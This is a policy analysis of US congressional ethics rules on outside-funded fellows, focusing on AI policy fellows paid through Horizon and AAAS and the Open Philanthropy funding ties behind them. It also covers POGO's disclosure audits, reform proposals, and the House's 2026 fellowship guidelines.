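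Mundie defended company money by arguing that good policy needs "the people who actually are doing the stuff". That is a good reason to listen to industry, but not a reason for industry to pay the staff. The rules already let an office consult Microsoft's engineers as often as it likes, and even accept draft legislation from them. Also, only two of the six fellows had worked at big technology companies.

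A better version of the argument is that there is little point in bringing in an expert who then has to avoid their own field. Stretton had answered this in earlier testimony to a House committee, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, saying that the programmes exist to educate the fellows, "not to provide free labor for congressional offices". That is a correct account of the rule, so the rule works against the main reason offices want AI fellows.

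### A Horizon fellow on the House Science Committee

Here the host confirmed that the fellow worked on its AI priorities, which it said included innovation and American competitiveness.

Horizon's new recruits fit the House definition of a fellow poorly, because they leave their old jobs and Horizon pays them. Horizon offered its 2026 class $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. Junior fellows are hardly mid-career, and in 2023 the programme was too new to confidently call established.

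The mismatch probably makes no difference, because Horizon's terms look much like those of the visiting fellow in the manual. For the 2026 class, Horizon's terms included $15,000 towards health care.

Little of the Science Committee's AI work would benefit Horizon itself, unless it involved something like federal money for technology fellowships. Under the looser Example 9, the fellow could work on nearly any AI bill.

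A benefit to Open Philanthropy matters only if the fellow is "affiliated" with it. A fellow from the first class arguably is affiliated, having applied to a fellowship that Open Philanthropy advertised under its own name. The case is weaker for a later fellow whom Horizon both chose and paid. Even if a fellow is affiliated, one would have to say that a foundation "benefits" when Congress adopts a policy it likes, which stretches the word.

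One passage in the manual supports a stricter reading. The House Ethics Committee says there that foreign nationals are under the same restrictions as other fellows and should "thus" not work on "any matter of interest" to their employer or the programme's sponsor. Under this wording, a fellow could break the rule even if nobody benefited. But the passage concerns employers and sponsors, and Horizon says it has no policy goals of its own. The fellow was therefore probably within the rules, mostly because the House committee has never addressed a sponsor's funders.

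### Does a belief about AI risk count as an interest?

Open Philanthropy cared about AI mainly because it thought advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. Stretton's objection applied to funders with policy goals as well as those with money at stake. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers could gain. He described Horizon's programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That was an exaggeration, because the funder was a foundation, though it had ties to two AI companies.

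The replies were mostly about money. Levine said it was "misguided" to think that "pecuniary interests" motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees. He added that Open Philanthropy funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophic risk. Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave to nonprofits, which was to address safety and security.

His pledge to give away any returns means he would not get richer if Anthropic did well. But the philanthropy that had paid for the fellows would still gain, because it would receive the money and have more to spend on its causes, including AI policy. Levine's statement that Luke Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic also left out Holden Karnofsky, whose wife was Anthropic's president.

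In the Senate, though, the financial question may not matter much. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest* page gives the example of a fellow whose sponsor is "interested in federal tax policies regarding small businesses", and says the fellow may not work on those policies. The committee treats the sponsor's interest in the subject as enough, without asking whether the sponsor would save any tax or which policy it prefers. The example isn't conclusive, because the sponsor could be a trade association whose members would save money.

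It takes the same approach to its own staff. According to the same page, an aide who handles veterans' policy may not take an unpaid seat on the board of a charity that advocates for veterans. The committee calls this a "subject matter conflict". The comparison with fellows is imperfect because a board member has legal duties to the charity, but a fellow depends on the sponsor for a salary, which is at least as strong a tie.

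A serious counterargument is that if any strong view about a subject counts as an interest, a health foundation cannot pay for a fellow who works on health, and many respectable fellowships would break the rules. The Senate Ethics Committee's manual gives federal employees some leeway. A naval officer on a fellowship may work on matters of general interest to the Navy, but not on issues that could particularly benefit her or her position. One could apply the same distinction to foundations and let a Horizon fellow work on AI in general. But the committee says it gives officers this leeway because public money pays their salaries, which is not true of Horizon's fellows. It also says that most entities have "legislative interests", a phrase that easily covers a foundation with a large programme on AI policy.

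The House texts focus more on whether a fellow's work benefits the sponsor, but the House Ethics Committee has also worried about motives. In a case from the 106th Congress (1999–2000) about a member whose former chief of staff kept working for him unpaid, the committee warned that such helpers "may have [their] own agenda". It gave this as the reason that even fellows from established programmes should not have duties that benefit their sponsors.

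A test based only on money would also miss much influence. The Washington Examiner reported that effective altruists tend to favour export controls on advanced chips because they worry about China's military use of AI. A fellow could promote those controls without any funder profiting.

Open Philanthropy's concern with AI risk probably was an interest under the Senate rules. Zwetsloot's strongest point is that Horizon is a separate organisation which does not direct fellows to particular offices, and that its programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Horizon also reported no lobbying on its 2022 tax return. This helps to clear Horizon as the sponsor, but the umbrella passage requires the committee to consider the funder, Open Philanthropy, too.

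### Would licensing have helped OpenAI and Anthropic?

Raji thought licensing would protect the leading AI companies, while Levine thought it would mainly burden them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, agreed with Raji that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies.

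Both sides may be right, but about different competitors. If the law requires a licence only for models above some very high level of capability, a start-up with a small model pays nothing, as Levine said. But a start-up that wants to build a model as strong as OpenAI's needs a licence as well as the computing power, which protects OpenAI from its most threatening rivals. The strength of that protection depends on the threshold and on how hard the licence is to get.

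This dispute matters less to the ethics question than the coverage suggested. The Senate wordings require a fellow to avoid issues "related to" a funder's interest, and a law that burdens a company is as related to its interest as one that helps it. Only the House rule requires a benefit for a violation.

### Does an intermediary hide the funder?

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado, had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, which reviews allegations against House members. He thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC having an "ostensibly arm's-length foundation" pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

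The evidence that anyone tried to hide anything is weak. Open Philanthropy had published the first class of fellows on its website, and Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress and AAAS, also fund fellows.

But Skaggs was right about the effect on the public record. Rule 41, as printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires the supervisor to identify "the source of the compensation" and the amount "paid by such source". The "source" most naturally means whoever pays the fellow. A supervisor who wrote "Horizon" or "AAAS" on Form 41.6 would have filled it in correctly, but anyone who read it would have learned nothing about Open Philanthropy or Microsoft.

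Tax records would not have helped much in identifying Horizon's donors in 2023. The public copy of Horizon's return omits their names. Good Ventures reported the grant in its own filings, but Cause IQ did not add it to its database until August 2024, ten months after Politico's article.

Stretton had found a related problem with an earlier AAAS fellow. The fellow's paperwork named AAAS as the source of pay, but the money came from IEEE-USA, an industry group for engineers. Stretton treated this as an error that could be fixed by filling in the form correctly. For the rapid response cohort, however, AAAS apparently pooled money from many donors and paid the fellows itself, so even an accurate form would not name the companies.

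A supervising senator had less excuse for not knowing, because the manual's conflict check covers every source of funds. None of the offices told Politico whether they had done the check.

### Breaches of law, ethics and the rules

The senators' offices mostly replied that members make the decisions. Blumenthal's spokesperson said that he "makes his own, independent decisions on policy", and Heinrich's and Wyden's offices said much the same. This is no doubt true, but members also make the decisions when paid aides advise them, and conflict-of-interest rules still apply to those aides. An adviser can shape a decision by choosing which options the senator sees. A list of the subjects that the fellow had to avoid would have been a more useful reply, but no office gave one.

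Zach Graves, executive director of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, criticised the two Congressional Black Caucus Foundation fellowships "presented by" Google and Facebook. "Is it illegal? Probably not," he told Bordelon. "Is it unethical? Almost certainly." He was not talking about Horizon or AAAS. Each of the two fellowships carried a single company's name, so there is a good case that the fellow was affiliated with that company and should have avoided work that would benefit it.

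Graves's distinction leaves out a third possibility, the most important one here, that a fellow can obey every law and still break the rules of the House or Senate, which the chambers enforce themselves. The criminal law covers much less. The House Ethics Committee notes that paid fellows come under two criminal statutes, which forbid them to represent anyone before a federal agency or in certain matters where the government has an interest. A fellow who secretly acted as a funder's agent might break those laws, but one who drafted a bill that the funder happened to like almost certainly would not.

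Searches turned up no complaint, advisory opinion or ethics committee finding about the AI fellows. The Senate Ethics Committee lists letters to senators since January 2023 on subjects from campaign activity to prediction markets, but none on fellows. Both ethics committees also advise individual offices confidentially, so a senator who asked about a Horizon or AAAS fellow in 2023 could have received an answer that neither side published.

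## How well are the rules followed, and what changes have been proposed?

Senate offices have often failed to file the required forms, and House offices did not have to file any until 2026. The evidence on the Senate comes mainly from two POGO audits, which cover the period only up to July 2018 and so do not include the AI fellows.

### Missing forms

In 2016 POGO reviewed all 2,014 fellowship forms then available at the Senate Office of Public Records, dating back to 1988. It reported in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* that about 27% did not give the source of the fellow's pay and about 24% did not give the amount. Two years later it reviewed 630 more forms, mostly from 2016 to 2018, for *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. Of the 442 report forms the Senate had received since the first audit, about 14% did not give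 the source and about 14% did not give the amount.

In the second audit, POGO also gave lower figures for 1988–2016, about 16% and 17% of "report forms". Stretton repeated them in his testimony to Congress, and neither text explains the change. The forms had become much more complete by 2018 if the first figures are right, but had hardly improved if the later ones are.

Even an incomplete form shows that an office had a fellow. To find fellows with no form at all, POGO compared the Senate's files with the alumni lists that some sponsors publish. AAAS listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018. Only 42% had at least one of the two required forms on file, and 30% had both, so more than 130 placements had neither. The rates for the American Political Science Association's 89 placements were slightly lower, at 37% and 26%. AAAS said its list was incomplete, so its true rate could be higher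 or lower.

Compliance seemed to be improving. Half of the 26 AAAS fellows who served in the Senate in 2017–18 had both forms on file. But earlier gaps in filing could last years. POGO found 82 forms from Senator Ron Wyden's office for 1997 to 2000 and none for 2001 to 2011, although another sponsor's list showed a fellow there in 2009. Wyden's office later took one of the AAAS rapid response fellows.

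POGO thought that many offices did not know the rules, partly because congressional staff change jobs often. Some of the mistakes support this. Over more than 20 years, Senator Herb Kohl's office filed forms for four people that named Kohl as the source of their pay. At least two of them appear to have been ordinary staff. POGO itself gave one deadline for Form 41.4 in 2016 and a different one in Stretton's testimony.

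Ignorance of the rules cannot fully explain noncompliance, though. AAAS told POGO that its congressional fellows attend a half-day ethics session, usually taught by staff from the two ethics committees. Training the fellows may not help much with Form 41.6, because supervisors are responsible for that form.

### The nuclear society's fellow

POGO also found fellows whose work was much better documented than any AI fellow's. One joined the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee in early 2016 with $60,000 in funding from the American Nuclear Society, a scientific organisation of about 11,000 people that also lobbies for nuclear power. The committee was then working on the Energy Policy Modernization Act, a broad energy bill.

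The society had lobbied for a separate nuclear bill, which the Senate then added to the energy bill as an amendment. The society had also called for research on advanced reactors at federal sites, and it endorsed the combined bill, which would have let national laboratories host tests of privately funded experimental reactors. In a post on the society's blog, the fellow described working on the bill and "a number of associated amendments". Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked the fellow by name when the bill passed the Senate in April 2016. The bill never became law, and the fellow later joined the committee's staff.

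The society told POGO that it had an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows while they were in Congress and complied with all relevant ethics laws and regulations. POGO did not accuse the society of using the fellow to manipulate legislation, and no public record shows which sections the fellow worked on. But the Senate rule depends on the subject the fellow works on, so the sponsor's distance is a weak defence. If the society counts as part of the nuclear industry, the arrangement probably breached even the Senate's narrower wording.

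A sponsor can also benefit without influencing the text of a bill. Sandia National Laboratories, which works mainly on nuclear weapons, has sent about two dozen fellows to Congress. In a 2009 report that POGO quoted, one of them wrote that the lab gained an employee who could "translate the political landscape into opportunities for the lab". A Sandia spokesman said its fellows never worked on issues that affected the labs. Even if that is true, the lab got back someone who knew how the committees worked and whom to call, and neither Senate form would disclose that benefit.

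### POGO's proposals

Stretton made five main proposals to the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, a temporary bipartisan committee on how to make Congress work better. He submitted them during the 117th Congress (2021–22), probably for the committee's April 2021 hearing on fellowships. They predate the dispute over AI fellows and would have solved only some of the problems it raised.

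| Proposal | What it would have done in the AI dispute | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| The House adopts the Senate's disclosure rules | Put the House Science Committee's Horizon fellow, and the fellow's pay, on the public record | The form would have named Horizon but not Open Philanthropy |
| Both chambers put the forms online | Let anyone look up the fellows' sponsors without visiting a Senate office | Incomplete and missing forms |
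| Both chambers enforce the rules and train offices | Made it likelier that offices filed the forms and checked for conflicts | The disagreement over what counts as a funder's interest |
| Former fellows may not lobby their host office for a year | Stopped a fellow from going straight to a company and lobbying the same senator | The fellow's work while in the office, and lobbying of every other office |
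| Sponsors disclose more about their fellows | Possibly revealed the funders, if Congress had asked for them | The funders, if sponsors had only copied POGO's own practice |

The lobbying ban has the least to do with the AI dispute, since the critics objected to what fellows might do while they worked in Congress. It would also be stricter than the rule for many permanent aides, because the House's post-employment restrictions apply only to staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary.

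The last proposal drew on POGO's experience running its own congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019. Its two fellows in 2018 worked on House committees, one for a Republican and one for a Democrat. POGO published each fellow's stipend, length of service and supervising office. The fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and POGO limited its contact with them to matters such as pay and administration. It also asked finalists about their other affiliations, and some had to sell assets or stay out of certain work. Stretton called this "the gold standard" and said it had not been an undue burden.

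POGO's system was stricter than the Senate's, and a sponsor like Horizon could copy most of it. But the published report, as Stretton described it, did not list POGO's donors. A Horizon report on the same model would have shown what the fellow earned and where, but would not have mentioned Moskovitz.

POGO gave an example of this gap in 2018. The Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies had sent four fellows to Congress, and its funders included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. The fellows' forms correctly named the institute as the source of their pay, and POGO pointed out that no rule required them to name anyone else. But Stretton did not clearly ask for such a requirement in any of the five proposals.

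At the April 2021 hearing, Travis Moore, the founder of the fellowship programme TechCongress, proposed in his *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) that the House keep a public register of all fellows with outside pay. It would list "the original source of those funds and any pass-through entities", the amount, and the office where the fellow worked. Entries for the first Horizon class would have named Open Philanthropy, and arguably Moskovitz and Tuna as well.

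Moore's register would be harder to run for a programme with mixed funding. AAAS would have had to list every donor to the rapid response cohort, or decide which donor's money paid for which fellow. If it had listed Horizon as a donor, someone would then have had to ask where Horizon's money came from. Congress would need to set a minimum amount and decide how far back to trace the money. Still, the register was the only proposal of the period that dealt directly with the problem Politico later reported.

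Moore also complained that the House ethics committee's staff were often unwilling to take questions from fellowship programmes, and he asked for a named contact. Sponsors write the terms of these fellowships, so it would help if they could find out what the rules mean.

### The shortage of technical staff

The main defence of fellowships is that Congress badly needs the help. Derek Kilmer, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, opened its April hearing by saying that Congress "desperately needs the expertise that fellows can provide" (*Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience*, 2022).

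The Office of Technology Assessment, which studied scientific and technical questions for members of Congress, closed in 1995. Moore told Bordelon that its closure was a major cause of today's shortage of technical expertise in Congress. Moore estimated in 2021 that fewer than 20 of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a technology background. He did not think the problem was a lack of candidates, because 865 technologists had applied to his programmes in the previous year.

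In 2013, for example, Moore was legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, who had to vote on a bill about sharing information on cyber threats. Moore needed to know what counted as personally identifiable information and what it would mean for a company to anonymise data. He found nobody in Congress who could tell him, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist. He told Bordelon that this made him "deeply uncomfortable", and that fellows who understand technology can be "firmer checks on special interests".

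This is a good argument, because it compares the fellow with the person an office would otherwise ask. An aide who can't judge a technical claim has to trust whoever makes it, and that is often a company with money at stake. But everyone in the room knows who is paying a lobbyist, so Moore could discount what he heard. If a fellow's pay came through two nonprofits, colleagues might not know there was anything to discount.

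The shortage is also a reason to add technical staff however they are funded, including with public money. The Wyden aide who spoke to Bordelon called fellowships an "essential pathway" for recruiting mid-career experts, but also described congressional offices as "woefully underfunded and understaffed".

The shortage is an awkward defence under the rules because, as Stretton points out, fellowships are not meant to supply free labour. Offices don't always see it that way. One fellow quoted by POGO wrote that fellows look like "a year's worth of free work from some very competent people".

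Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, accepted that philanthropy was filling a real gap. But he objected that technology fellows usually leave within a year or two, telling Bordelon that Congress therefore has to keep starting again with new people and never builds its own expertise.

TechCongress's figures partly support his point. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of its fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. By the end of 2025, TechCongress had placed 130 fellows, and 35 of them (about 27%) had gone on to full-time congressional jobs, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers*. Most of the expertise does leave, but more than a quarter is a respectable share given that the offices paid nothing for the fellowship year. Of the five fellows hired in 2025, one joined Senator Cynthia Lummis's office to cover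 AI and export controls, among other subjects, and another joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on technology export controls.

### Other ways to pay for expertise

Permanent staff would completely solve the problem of outside funding, since only Congress would pay them. Stretton asked the select committee to keep pressing for the money to hire them. Permanent staff would probably stay longer than fellows, but not always for long, because Congress pays experts much less than industry does. Moore said some of his applicants were willing to take six-figure pay cuts. Money was still the obstacle in 2023. Zach Graves, who had called the Google and Facebook fellowships unethical, told Bordelon that year that outside fellowships were the least bad option if Congress would not pay for staff. He called programmes like TechCongress and AAAS a valuable "stopgap".

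Public money can also pay for fellows. In the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress allowed the Defense Department to set up a one-year Technology and National Security Fellowship, partly in congressional offices, for people with scientific and technical training. The fellows are treated as federal employees under the law. Moore, whose programme was the model for the fellowship, wanted Congress to expand it and create similar ones with other agencies. Public funding would remove the private funder but not every conflict of interest, since the Defense Department has a strong interest in the contents of defence bills. The fellows would also still leave after a year.

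TechCongress still relies on private funding but tries to choose its funders more carefully. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, funded its launch. Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that TechCongress had since cut its ties to technology money and, for two years, had refused corporate donations and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. It also avoids fellowships on a single technology. Moore said it was "a red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency.

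These policies would have ruled out the rapid response cohort, which had both corporate money and a single subject. They do less to address the complaint about Horizon. Foundations can have policy goals too, and the Senate's rule on umbrella programmes would require an office to ask about the goals of Knight and Ford as well as those of Open Philanthropy. Some of TechCongress's money may also have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, through a grant from Horizon. Fellows in a general programme can still work on AI. In late 2023 TechCongress had fellows working on AI policy for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and Senator John Thune.

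The ban on single-subject fellowships probably matters more for its effect on who applies. A programme that looks for general technologists is less likely to fill Congress with people who share one view of one technology, which was Deborah Raji's worry about Horizon.

### What the House changed

The select committee took up few of these ideas. Its recommendations of 29 July 2021, listed in the Congressional Institute's *The Select Committee's Recommendations to Increase Staff Capacity, Diversity, and Inclusion* (2021), included an office or coordinator for interns and fellows, and clearer rules so that fellows could have the same phones and laptops as staff. None concerned who pays fellows or whether former fellows may lobby.

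Security concerns led the House to return to the question of money. In a report dated 27 June 2023, which accompanied its *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023), the House Appropriations Committee told the Sergeant at Arms, the House's chief security officer, to study how offices take on and supervise fellows. The instruction came more than three months before Bordelon's first article, so Politico did not prompt it.

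The Sergeant at Arms concluded that "the lack of knowledge about who funds fellowships could create a significant vulnerability". The fear was that people could infiltrate Congress by offering an office a free fellow. The Committee on House Administration's *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives* (2025) sets out the guidelines that followed. Since 3 January 2026, a House office must submit a signed agreement at least two days before a fellow starts, certifying that the office will follow certain House rules. Without the agreement, the fellow gets no House ID or network account. Fellows may serve for at most 12 months in any five years.

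This gives the House its first record of its fellows and its first automatic penalty. An office can forget to file a Senate form for ten years, but it will notice on the first morning if its fellow can't get into the building's computer network. The time limit would also rule out a case like one POGO found in the Senate, where an engineers' group paid a fellow in Harry Reid's office $120,000 a year for almost four years. The drawback is more turnover. Horizon has arranged placements of up to two years, and a House office that wants to keep a fellow that long now has to hire them.

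The new form does less to address the problem the Sergeant at Arms identified. The Committee on House Administration describes it as a certificate of compliance and does not mention any question about funders or any public access. In the same document, the committee says that fellows "typically do not take part in professional development and educational programming". It was explaining why the House's new intern office does not serve fellows, and sponsors may train fellows themselves. The remark is still odd, because fellows may legally work in the House only if their fellowship is mainly educational.

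The *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023), which the Committee on House Administration updated on 25 June 2026, still only "strongly encouraged" offices to make a written agreement with a fellow. It also requires each House committee to list the staff it has borrowed from federal agencies, with their start and end dates, in a monthly report that is posted online, but a committee does not have to tell the public when it takes a fellow from Horizon.
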